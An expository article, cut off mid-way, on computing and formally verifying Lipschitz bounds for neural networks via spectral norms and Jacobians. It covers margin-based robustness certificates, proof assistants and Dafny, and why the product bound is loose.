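# Formally verified Lipschitz bounds for neural networks from spectral norms and Jacobians

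## Lipschitz bounds and machine-checked proof: the background

A Lipschitz bound for a neural network is a number that limits how far the network's output can move when its input moves by a given distance. If the bound is 10, any two inputs that lie 0.1 apart produce outputs at most 1 apart. Researchers use such bounds mainly to show that a small disturbance of an image or a sensor reading cannot change a classifier's answer. For the simplest kind of network, the bound follows from a short linear algebra argument. Researchers have begun using computers to check that argument, and the programs that apply it, step by step.

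The condition is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a professor of mathematics at Bonn. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), he wrote down a slightly more general form of it in an 1864 study of Fourier series. A decade later, he used it to determine when a differential equation has only one solution.

### Networks, distances and Lipschitz constants

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. It takes a vector $x$, for example the brightness of each pixel in an image, and sets $z_0 = x$. Each layer multiplies the current vector by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a constant vector $b_k$ (the bias), and applies an activation function $\rho$ to every entry. The last layer usually omits the activation:

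$$z_k = \rho(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k) \quad (k = 1, \dots, K-1), \qquad F(x) = W_K z_{K-1} + b_K.$$

Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The most important activation here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The convolutional layers of image networks fit the same scheme, since a convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, though a large one with many repeated entries. In a classifier, $F(x)$ holds one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

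Distance means Euclidean distance, $\|x - y\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$. The Lipschitz constant of $F$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

A Lipschitz bound is any number proved to be at least as large as this constant. Many papers use "Lipschitz constant" for both, which has caused confusion. For example, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work gave the constant of the sigmoid activation as 1, when it is 1/4. The earlier figure is a valid bound, but it is four times the constant. For ReLU the constant is 1, because ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

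Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The function $x^2$ gets steeper without limit, so no single $L$ works for the whole number line, but $L = 6$ works on the interval from −3 to 3. A bound that holds for all inputs is global, and one that holds only on a stated region is local. ReLU networks as defined above always have a finite global constant. Standard self-attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind large language models, does not. Luo and colleagues report that its sensitivity grows with the size of the input, so it has only local bounds. They also report that computing a network's exact constant is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as networks grow, and in practice people use bounds instead.

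### Singular values and the spectral norm

The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another, since $(Wx + b) - (Wy + b) = W(x - y)$. So before the activation, how far a layer can push two points apart depends only on how much $W$ can stretch a vector.

The singular value decomposition gives, for every matrix $W$, perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ in the input space and perpendicular unit vectors $f_1, f_2, \dots$ in the output space such that $We_i = s_i f_i$, with $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. The numbers $s_i$ are the singular values of $W$. Any input vector perpendicular to all the $e_i$ goes to zero. Geometrically, the matrix rotates the space (perhaps with a reflection), stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and rotates it again. It sends the unit sphere to an ellipsoid whose semi-axes have lengths $s_i$, flat in any direction where $s_i$ is zero.

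That the longest semi-axis is also the greatest possible stretch takes one line, which Yang (2024), in *MATH-GA2120 Linear Algebra II*, sets out for students. Write a unit vector as $x = \sum_i x_i e_i$, so that $\sum_i x_i^2 = 1$. The vectors $f_i$ are perpendicular, so Pythagoras gives

$$\|Wx\|^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 x_i^2 \;\le\; s_1^2 \sum_i x_i^2 = s_1^2,$$

with equality when $x = e_1$. The greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector is its operator norm. For Euclidean distance this equals $s_1$ and also goes by the name of spectral norm, written $\|W\|$. It is the exact Lipschitz constant of the map $x \mapsto Wx + b$.

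A small example shows why eigenvalues will not do instead. The matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

has 1 as its only eigenvalue, which might suggest that it stretches nothing. Its singular values are about 1.618 and 0.618, so it turns the unit circle into an ellipse more than two and a half times as long as it is wide. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.732$. This norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the spectral norm, and it needs no decomposition to compute. The price is looseness. As Yang notes, the Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of up to $\sqrt r$, where $r$ is the number of non-zero singular values.

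Multiplying together the spectral norms of the layers and the Lipschitz constants of the activations gives a Lipschitz bound for the whole network, called the product bound.

### From a bound to a guarantee about predictions

Attackers can flip the predicted class of many trained networks with input changes too small to see. Testing a network against known attacks gives no guarantee about untried ones, and Brau and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong until someone improved the search for attacks. A Lipschitz bound limits how much any input change up to a given size can alter the network's output.

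Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts at $x$. The margin over a competing class $j$ is the difference of scores $m_j(x) = F_c(x) - F_j(x)$. Let $L_j$ be a margin Lipschitz bound, that is, a Lipschitz bound for $m_j$ as a function of the input. For any $x'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$,

$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x) - |m_j(x) - m_j(x')|$$
$$\ge\; m_j(x) - L_j\,\|x - x'\| \;\ge\; m_j(x) - L_j\,\varepsilon.$$

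If $m_j(x) > L_j\,\varepsilon$ for every competing class $j$, every margin is still positive at $x'$, so $c$ still has the highest score and the prediction has not changed. A certifier based on this test needs one run of the network and one comparison per competing class, because $L_j$ does not depend on the input and a program can compute it in advance. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, build their certifier on this inequality.

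An older version of the test uses a single Lipschitz bound $L$ for the whole vector of scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, require each margin to be at least $\sqrt 2\, L\,\varepsilon$. The factor $\sqrt 2$ appears because one score can rise while the other falls, so moving the score vector by a distance $d$ can change the difference between two of its entries by as much as $\sqrt 2\, d$. A sharper variant in the same paper multiplies a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two rows of the last weight matrix that produce the two scores. This gives a smaller bound on how much the margin can change when the two classes have similar rows.

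A certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a network that is confidently wrong at $x$ can be certified to remain wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Papers in the field therefore usually report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified.

Lipschitz bounds are also used outside certification. In learning theory, as Luo and colleagues explain, they appear in estimates of how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. In control engineering, a limit on how strongly a neural controller amplifies its input can help prove that a feedback loop stays stable.

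### Why the bound must never be too small

If a margin is 3 and its true Lipschitz constant is 10, the test guarantees the prediction up to a distance of 0.3. A program that overestimates the constant as 20 gives a distance of only 0.15, which is a weaker guarantee but still true. A program that underestimates it as 5 reports a distance of 0.6, but the prediction may change between 0.3 and 0.6.

For a particular network, the inequality often has enough slack to absorb a small underestimate of the Lipschitz constant, but this is not guaranteed. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) describes a Lipschitz function and a perturbation for which every step in the proof of the single-bound test is an equality, so no larger radius is safe if the Lipschitz constant is all one knows about the network.

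Tsuzuku and colleagues put four quantities in order. The margin divided by a computed bound is at most the margin divided by the true global constant, which is at most the margin divided by the local constant, which is at most the size of the smallest input change that alters the network's prediction. They then measured the gaps on a network trained without any control of its Lipschitz constant. The computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant, while the estimated global and local constants differed by only about 13 percent. They based the estimates on the largest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate the constants, so the bound may have been less loose than the factor of 40 suggests. As they note, the last inequality is also no longer guaranteed when the constants are underestimated. Such estimates can therefore help judge how loose a bound is,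 but they cannot certify robustness.

Tobler and colleagues show how much an underestimated Lipschitz constant can inflate a network's verified robustness. They took an ordinary network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.45 percent accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes roughly cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constants stay about the same. But a bug in a certifier that Leino and colleagues had published in 2021 made it compute very small constants for the altered network, and it reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42 percent at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the images that the certifier had passed, from a test set of 10,000. The margin inequality is still valid, but it assumes that $L_j$ is a genuine bound, and the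 constants the certifier computed were too small to be bounds.

### Proof assistants and program verifiers

Most certification methods come with a proof on paper. Tobler and colleagues argue that engineers already expect more of critical software such as cryptographic libraries, where a machine has checked proofs about the code itself. Two kinds of tool can do this.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the user states definitions and a theorem in a formal language that requires every detail to be explicit, including the norm, the kind of number and the class of networks. The user then builds the proof, mostly with commands that fill in routine steps automatically. In Lean and Rocq the result is a proof term, an expression that records every inference, and a small program called the kernel checks that this term proves the stated theorem. Isabelle normally stores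 no such term, but only its kernel can create an object of the type "theorem", so every step still passes through the kernel. In all three systems the automation need not be correct, because the kernel rejects any faulty argument it produces.

The kernel cannot check whether the definitions match what the reader has in mind. If a file defines distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, the kernel will accept a correct proof about that distance even if the reader meant a different one. It also cannot check whether the axioms, the statements a development assumes without proof, are true. Every proof assistant starts from a few axioms of logic, and users can add their own, such as a textbook inequality they do not want to prove. A false axiom makes every statement provable, so Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any given theorem. Axioms, definitions and kernel all belong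 to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the checked result to mean what its readers think.

Dafny, the tool that Tobler and colleagues chose, is a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The programmer writes executable code and attaches a contract. A "requires" clause states what must hold when the code starts, and an "ensures" clause states what will hold when it finishes. In the certifier, one method takes a matrix and a number of iterations and returns a number, and its "ensures" clause states that this number is at least the matrix's operator norm. Dafny translates the code and contract into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove them for all permitted inputs. If the solver cannot complete a proof, the programmer can add loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop) or lemmas, which have contracts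 and proofs but are not part of the running program. The programmer can also leave a lemma unproved, and the solver then treats it as an axiom.

In ordinary use, Dafny has no small kernel that rechecks the solver's work. Its trusted base therefore includes the translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs, as well as the compiler. In return, users get a guarantee about the code they compile, with most of the proof steps found automatically. Proof assistants can also verify working code, and Isabelle users have done so for an operating-system kernel. But general theorems of linear algebra are easier to develop in a proof assistant, while a program verifier is better suited to code full of loops and arrays.

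### A theorem, a number or a program

The phrase "formally verified Lipschitz bound" can refer to three different achievements.

One can verify a theorem about all networks, for example that the product of the spectral norms of a ReLU network's weight matrices is always a Lipschitz bound for that network. The theorem only has to be proved once, but getting a numerical bound for a particular network still requires finding its spectral norms.

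One can verify a bound for a single network, for example that its Lipschitz constant is at most 11.3. The proof uses the network's actual weights, so it does not carry over to a retrained network. An unverified program may propose the bound, provided that a trustworthy check confirms it. For instance, to confirm that a matrix $W$ has spectral norm at most $\sigma$, it is enough to show that $\sigma^2 I - W^{\mathsf T} W$ has no negative eigenvalue, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

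Another approach is to verify the code that computes the bound, by proving that the program returns a value no smaller than the spectral norm for every matrix it accepts. After retraining, the same program can run on the new weights without a new proof. However, the guarantee covers only that program, and only under the kind of arithmetic specified in its contract. This approach would have ruled out the bug behind the 8,682 attacked images, whereas a machine-checked proof of the general theorem would not have.

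## The bound from the spectral norms of the weight matrices

The product bound comes from following two inputs through the network and bounding the distance between their intermediate vectors at every layer. The proof uses no calculus, so it applies to ReLU even though ReLU has no derivative at zero.

### The proof, layer by layer

Let $z_k$ and $z_k'$ be the outputs of layer $k$ on inputs $x$ and $y$. The bias cancels when we subtract the layer's two pre-activations, so their difference is $W_k(z_{k-1} - z_{k-1}')$, which has length at most $\|W_k\|\,\|z_{k-1} - z_{k-1}'\|$.

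ReLU cannot increase that length. Take two numbers $a > b$. If both are positive, ReLU leaves their distance unchanged. If neither is positive, ReLU sends both to zero. If $a$ is positive and $b$ is not, the distance afterwards is $a$, and before it was $a - b$, which is at least as large. No coordinate of the difference grows, so its Euclidean length does not grow either, and for every hidden layer

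$$\|z_k - z_k'\| \;\le\; \|W_k\|\,\|z_{k-1} - z_{k-1}'\|.$$

The last layer has no activation and satisfies the same inequality. Chaining the inequalities from the last layer back to the input gives the product bound:

$$\|F(x) - F(y)\| \;\le\; \|W_K\|\,\|W_{K-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|\;\|x - y\|.$$

The chaining step works for any Lipschitz functions. If $h$ scales the distance between any two points by at most a factor of $L_h$, and $g$ by at most $L_g$, then $g \circ h$ scales it by at most $L_g L_h$. An activation with a Lipschitz constant other than 1 therefore contributes that constant as an extra factor at each hidden layer. Computing the bound takes one spectral norm per layer, and the result doesn't depend on the biases or the data.

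### Other activations, skip connections and attention

For an activation that acts on each entry separately, the Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope. Luo and colleagues list the constants of common activations. Tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, have constant 1. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a factor $\alpha$ instead of replacing them with zero, has constant 1 as long as $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. GELU and Swish, two smooth activations common in recent networks, have larger constants, about 1.13 and 1.1 respectively. Because the constants multiply across layers, a program that used 1 for GELU would compute a product too small by a factor of about 3.4 after ten layers, and the result might no longer be a bound.

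Many deep networks contain residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + \phi(x)$. By the triangle inequality, $1 + L_\phi$ bounds the block's Lipschitz constant, where $L_\phi$ is a Lipschitz bound for $\phi$. Twenty consecutive blocks with $L_\phi = 0.5$ have a combined bound of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300. The true constant can be much lower, because $\phi$ may cancel some or all of the identity. If $\phi(x) = -x$, the block outputs zero everywhere, so its true constant is 0, but the bound is 2. Luo and colleagues prove a general version of the bound for networks whose connections skip layers in an arbitrary pattern. It is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path.

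The method fails for ordinary dot-product attention, which has only local bounds. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove this, and a simple case shows the reason. Suppose that each of $N$ tokens is a single number $x_i$. Attention replaces $x_i$ with a weighted average of all the tokens, in which token $j$ has a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$ for some fixed $a > 0$. When $x_i = 0$ all the weights are equal. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards one end of the range of tokens, and the more spread out the tokens are, the further this moves the average. The exact rate of change is

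$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{N} + a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1, \dots, x_N).$$

With $a = 1$ and the three tokens 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67. With 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. The variance has no upper limit, so no single $L$ works for all inputs.

Kim and colleagues obtain a global bound by replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance and using the same matrix for queries and keys, the two projections of the tokens that attention compares. For Euclidean distance, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt N \log N$, where $N$ is the sequence length.

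### A bound for each margin

The margin Lipschitz bound behind the sharper test of Tsuzuku and colleagues takes only a few lines to derive. Write $w_c$ and $w_j$ for the rows of $W_K$ that produce the scores of classes $c$ and $j$. The margin is

$$m_j(x) = (w_c - w_j)\cdot z_{K-1} + (b_c - b_j),$$

where $b_c$ and $b_j$ are the corresponding entries of the last bias. The bias terms cancel between two inputs, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, gives

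$$|m_j(x) - m_j(y)| \;\le\; \|w_c - w_j\|\;\|W_{K-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|\;\|x - y\|.$$

The factor in front of $\|x-y\|$ is the margin Lipschitz bound $L_j$. It is the bound for a network whose last layer is the single row $w_c - w_j$. The spectral norm of a one-row matrix is the length of the row, so the last layer's norm needs no singular value computation. To justify using the length, Tobler and colleagues prove the Cauchy–Schwarz step in Dafny. A ten-class network needs 45 such bounds, one for each pair of classes, and they all share the product of spectral norms over the earlier layers.

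The margin bound is never worse than the single-bound test with its factor of $\sqrt 2$. The row difference $w_c - w_j$ is $W_K^{\mathsf T}$ applied to the vector with 1 in entry $c$, −1 in entry $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt 2$, and a matrix and its transpose have the same spectral norm, so $\|w_c - w_j\| \le \sqrt 2\,\|W_K\|$.

### A worked example

The following network has two inputs and two classes:

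$$N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network has no biases, and its two scores are the outputs of its ReLU units. It fits the general scheme if the last layer is the identity matrix. The margin of class 1 over class 2 is $m(x) = N_1(x) - N_2(x)$, and the row difference is $(1, -1)$, which has length $\sqrt 2$.

The spectral norm of $A$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of

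$$A^{\mathsf T} A = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so $\|A\| = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.708$, and the margin Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt 2 \cdot \sqrt{45} = \sqrt{90} \approx 9.487$.

At the input $x = (2, -1)$, the matrix gives $Ax = (6, 3)$. Both entries are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The network predicts class 1 with a margin of 3. The certified radius is $3/9.487 \approx 0.316$, so every input closer to $x$ than this gets the same prediction.

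For a network this small, we can also compute the true distance to the nearest tie. While both units are on, the margin equals $3x_1 - (4x_1 + 5x_2) = -x_1 - 5x_2$, which is zero on the line $x_1 + 5x_2 = 0$. The distance from $(2,-1)$ to this line is $3/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.588$. The nearest point on the line is about $(2.115, -0.423)$, where both units are still on and both scores are about 6.35. The first unit turns off only at a distance of 2, so no tie lies closer. The certificate is correct, but it covers only a little more than half of the safe distance.

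### Why the product is too large

The example illustrates the main cause of the gap, a mismatch between the direction the first layer stretches most and the direction that affects the margin most. $A$ stretches most along the diagonal $(1, 1)$, sending the unit vector in that direction to $(3, 9)/\sqrt 2$, whose length is 6.708. The margin changes most when the two scores move in opposite directions, but here they rise together. With both units on, a unit step along the diagonal therefore changes the margin by only $6/\sqrt 2 \approx 4.243$. The product bound would be exact only if $A$ mapped its most-stretched direction to a vector along $(1, -1)$.

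Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, show that the bound is exact for deep networks only if there is such an alignment at every layer, and they estimate how loose it is otherwise. Suppose that each matrix stretches strongly in only one direction, and that these directions are random. Let the unit vector $u$ be the output direction of the vector that one layer stretches most, and $v$ the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU keeps some coordinates of $u$ and sets the others to zero. The most sensitive case keeps exactly the coordinates in which $u$ and $v$ have the same sign, or exactly those in which their signs differ. Even then, the absolute value of the inner product between the masked $u$ and $v$ approaches $1/\pi$ as the layers get wider, whereas perfect alignment would give 1. A network with five weight matrices has four activation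 layers, so the product of the spectral norms would be too large by a factor of $\pi^4$, or about 97. This figure is idealised, because in a trained network the directions are not random and the other singular values are not negligible.

*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar explanation for two image networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. According to the paper, the direction that a layer would stretch the most is often outside the set of signals that the previous layer can produce, and ReLU and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small patch) tend to bring signals closer together.

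The product bound is also loose because its proof uses only the Lipschitz constant of ReLU. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the bound holds for every activation with Lipschitz constant 1, so it takes no advantage of the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. The absolute value, with slopes −1 and 1, also has constant 1. If it replaces ReLU in the example, the two scores can move in opposite directions, and the margin's Lipschitz constant rises from $\sqrt{41} \approx 6.403$ to $\sqrt{74} \approx 8.602$, while the product bound stays at 9.487.

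The Lipschitz constant also depends on the biases. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, construct a network with one input, one output and $d$ hidden ReLU units. The last layer alternately adds and subtracts the units' outputs. If all the biases are equal, these outputs cancel and the network's output is constant, so the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the units switch on at different inputs and the constant is $d/2$. The product bound is $d$ in both cases, and any method that ignores the biases must give both networks the same bound.

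Theory describes fairly completely how the gap grows with depth in untrained networks. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a single output, no biases and random weights at the scale commonly used to start training. If the layers are wide enough, the true Lipschitz constant is, up to a fixed factor, $\sqrt{d \ln(eL)}$, where $d$ is now the number of inputs and $L$ the number of hidden layers. Going from one hidden layer to eleven therefore multiplies this expression by less than 2. A random square matrix of this scale has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt 2$, so the ten additional matrices multiply the product bound by about 33,000.

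### Rescaling neurons

The bound is loose partly because it depends on how the weights are scaled, as well as on the function the network computes. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha t) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any positive $\alpha$, we can multiply all the weights into a hidden unit, and its bias, by $\alpha$ and divide the weights out of it by $\alpha$ without changing the function. This changes the spectral norms of the two matrices and, in general, their product.

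In the example, doubling the first row of $A$ and halving the weight that leaves the first unit gives

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{row difference } \left(\tfrac12, -1\right).$$

The spectral norm rises to about 7.914, but the length of the row difference falls from 1.414 to 1.118, so the margin bound drops from 9.487 to 8.848. The certified radius at $(2, -1)$ grows from 0.316 to 0.339. The best factor, about 1.59, lowers the bound to $\sqrt{74} \approx 8.602$. No rescaling can go lower, because the absolute value satisfies the same scaling rule as ReLU, so every rescaled bound must also hold for the network with absolute values in place of ReLU. Closing the rest of the gap requires using the slopes of ReLU.

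Rescaling can also worsen the bound, as Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent networks with arbitrarily large product bounds. They also tested rescaling on a network with three weight matrices and 100 units per hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Its product bound was 26.78. A standard optimiser, searching for the best factor for each neuron, reduced this to 21.94 in 31 seconds. They compared this with ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming (optimisation over matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues), which does use the slope limits of ReLU. ECLipsE took 4 minutes and 46 seconds to reach 17.88. Rescaling alone thus achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction.

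This kind of search suits formal verification well because nobody has to trust the optimiser. Any positive factors yield an equivalent network, so a poor choice only produces a larger bound. If the factors are powers of two, as in the doubling above, floating-point rescaling is exact unless a number is too large or too small to represent.

Multiplying a whole layer by one factor and dividing the next layer by the same factor is a special case that leaves the product bound unchanged. The halving and doubling by Tobler and colleagues therefore should not have lowered the faulty certifier's constants.

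### Criticism since 2013, and a reply

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) stated and proved the product bound for ReLU layers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and computed layer norms for AlexNet. They already called the result conservative, but suggested penalising these norms during training.

Scaman and Virmaux then measured the looseness in a setting where they could closely approximate the true constant. They trained ReLU networks with 20 units per layer on data with two input coordinates, and searched a fine grid of inputs for the network's steepest slope. They also computed an improved estimate, SeqLip, which shares each matrix's singular values between the two neighbouring activation layers and then finds, separately for each activation layer, the combination of activation slopes that gives the largest norm.

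| Weight layers | Product of Frobenius norms | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search (from below) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is about five times the constant that the grid search found with four layers, and more than a thousand times with ten. Using Frobenius norms instead makes the bound much looser. For AlexNet, the product bound was 36 million. SeqLip reduced this to about 5.5 million, but for large networks it relies on a heuristic search that can miss the maximum, so that figure is an estimate rather than a proved bound.

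Later researchers also found the product of spectral norms to be a loose bound. Among the examples Kuang and colleagues collect, Chen and colleagues described the product as "extremely loose" in 2020, and Béthune judged such bounds "often too high to provide meaningful certificates" in 2024. The looseness factors reported in this literature range from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$. Most researchers responded by looking for sharper bounds, often with semidefinite programming.

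Kuang and colleagues reply that the criticism applies to networks trained without regard to the bound. A large network can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, some of which have a much smaller product of spectral norms. Penalising this product during training can move the network towards those weights with little loss of accuracy. They prove that minimising the bound makes it exact in a simplified case, a chain of square matrices without activations whose product must equal the identity. The true constant is then 1, and the minimum of the bound is also 1, reached exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

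Their training method adds $\mu$ times the product bound to the loss, and periodically raises $\mu$ if the bound exceeds a chosen target and lowers it otherwise. They also replace ReLU with an activation that maps each entry $t$ to $(\cos t, \sin t)$. Since $\sin^2 t + \cos^2 t = 1$, this activation preserves the length of every small change, whereas ReLU can reduce a change to zero. Trigonometric identities let the weights replace the biases, which removes the ambiguity of the $d$-unit example.

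They tested the method on handwritten digits at ten target bounds between 10 and 100, and compared it with four architectures that satisfy the target by construction. The new method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest targets. At a target of 100, its loss was about 2.5 times lower than that of Sandwich, the next best. CPL, another of the four, did better at the three tightest targets. All the networks classified between 98.05 and 98.79 percent of the test images correctly, so the differences in loss hardly affected accuracy.

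In another experiment, networks compressed and reconstructed the digit images under a Lipschitz bound of 1, measured with a distance that training could adjust. The method's training error was 12 to 24 percent below that of principal component analysis, the best possible linear compression. The other constrained networks did about as well as the linear method or worse.

Kuang and colleagues also applied the penalty to ordinary ReLU networks, the kind that existing verified certifiers handle, with more mixed results. At targets of about 60 and above, these networks slightly outperformed Sandwich, but at a target of 10 their loss was roughly ten times that of CPL. In the compression task they never beat the linear method. Part of the success is therefore due to the new activation. The experiments also compare losses at a given bound, not the bound with the true constant. They show that training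 under the product bound can be competitive, but they do not measure how tight the bound is in nonlinear networks. Kuang and colleagues do cite one sign that it can be tight, from the work of Leino and colleagues, where the product bound became tight once the networks were trained to keep it small.

Other experiments confirm that training has a large influence on the product. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) controls it directly by shrinking any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a chosen limit down to that limit after every update. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) used a method that reduces only the singular values that are too large, together with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a limited spectral norm. On small colour photographs, a fully connected ReLU network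 trained this way had a bound of 15.2, while a conventionally trained network with the same accuracy of about 45 percent had a bound of 7,619. Both bounds use distances divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The network with the smaller bound also kept more of its accuracy under attack.

Small bounds have so far been hard to achieve for transformers without losing accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues modified the attention and residual layers so that a bound exists, and trained a model with 145 million parameters on text from the internet. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21 percent of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4 percent of an unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The network behaved far less extremely than that bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained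 model.

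## The bound from the Jacobian and its singular values

The product bound treats each layer separately, so it multiplies worst cases that may never occur at the same input. The Jacobian, the matrix of a function's partial derivatives at a point, describes all the layers acting together. Its spectral norm is the steepest slope of the network at that point. On a convex region, the largest of these slopes is the Lipschitz constant. Proving a bound this way is difficult because the proof has to cover the Jacobian at every input.

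### The mean value inequality

Let $U$ be an open convex region, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Suppose that $F$ is differentiable on $U$ and that its Jacobian satisfies $\|J(z)\| \le L$ at every $z$ in $U$. Then

$$\|F(y) - F(x)\| \le L\,\|y - x\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in } U.$$

For a function with one output, the mean value theorem says that somewhere on the segment the slope equals the average slope. With several outputs this is false. The point $(\cos t, \sin t)$ moves at speed 1 all the way round the circle and ends where it started, so its average velocity is zero. The proof therefore reduces the problem to one output. If $F(x) = F(y)$, there is nothing to show. Otherwise let $u$ be the unit vector pointing from $F(x)$ to $F(y)$, and define $h(t) = u \cdot F(x + t(y-x))$ for $t$ between 0 and 1. Then $h(1) - h(0) = \|F(y) -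 F(x)\|$, and the ordinary mean value theorem gives some $t$ with

$$\|F(y) - F(x)\| = h'(t) = u \cdot J(x + t(y-x))\,(y-x) \;\le\; L\,\|y-x\|.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of the spectral norm.

No number below the supremum of $\|J(z)\|$ over $U$ is a valid Lipschitz bound on $U$, because at any point $z$ in $U$, a very short step in the direction that $J(z)$ stretches most changes the output by almost $\|J(z)\|$ times the length of the step. The Lipschitz constant on $U$ is therefore exactly this supremum.

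The bound can fail if the region is not convex. For example, a function that equals 0 on the interval from −2 to −1 and 100 on the interval from 1 to 2 has zero derivative everywhere on these intervals, but its Lipschitz constant is 50. Luo and colleagues include the convexity condition in their survey. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states a more general version of the result for any open set, but its proof follows the segment from $x$ to $y$ and so needs convexity too. The balls and boxes used in certification are convex, so omitting the condition causes no error there.

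### The Jacobian of a network

If the activation is differentiable, the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the whole network as a product:

$$J(x) = W_K\, D_{K-1}(x)\, W_{K-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1.$$

Each $D_k(x)$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation at the inputs to layer $k$'s units. For ReLU, the slope is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, so the activation pattern determines the Jacobian. Multiplying out the product shows that the sensitivity of an output to an input is a sum over all the paths that connect them through units that are on, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Jordan and Dimakis use this description in their proofs.

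The singular value decomposition of $J(x)$ describes how the network responds to small changes near $x$. Let $s_1$ be the largest singular value, with right and left singular vectors $e_1$ and $f_1$, so that $J(x)e_1 = s_1 f_1$. A small step of length $\delta$ along $e_1$ moves the output by about $s_1\delta$ in the direction $f_1$. To first order, no step of the same length moves the output further, so the output is most sensitive to changes along $e_1$. For a function with a single output, such as a margin, the Jacobian is the gradient written as a row, so its only non-zero singular value is the gradient's length, and $e_1$ points along the gradient.

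The product bound also follows from this factorization. The spectral norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their spectral norms, and the spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value. With ReLU that entry is at most 1, so $\|J(x)\| \le \|W_K\| \cdots \|W_1\|$ wherever the Jacobian exists. Getting a smaller bound requires bounding the norm of the whole product, rather than of each matrix separately, and accounting for which activation patterns can occur.

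### Networks with kinks

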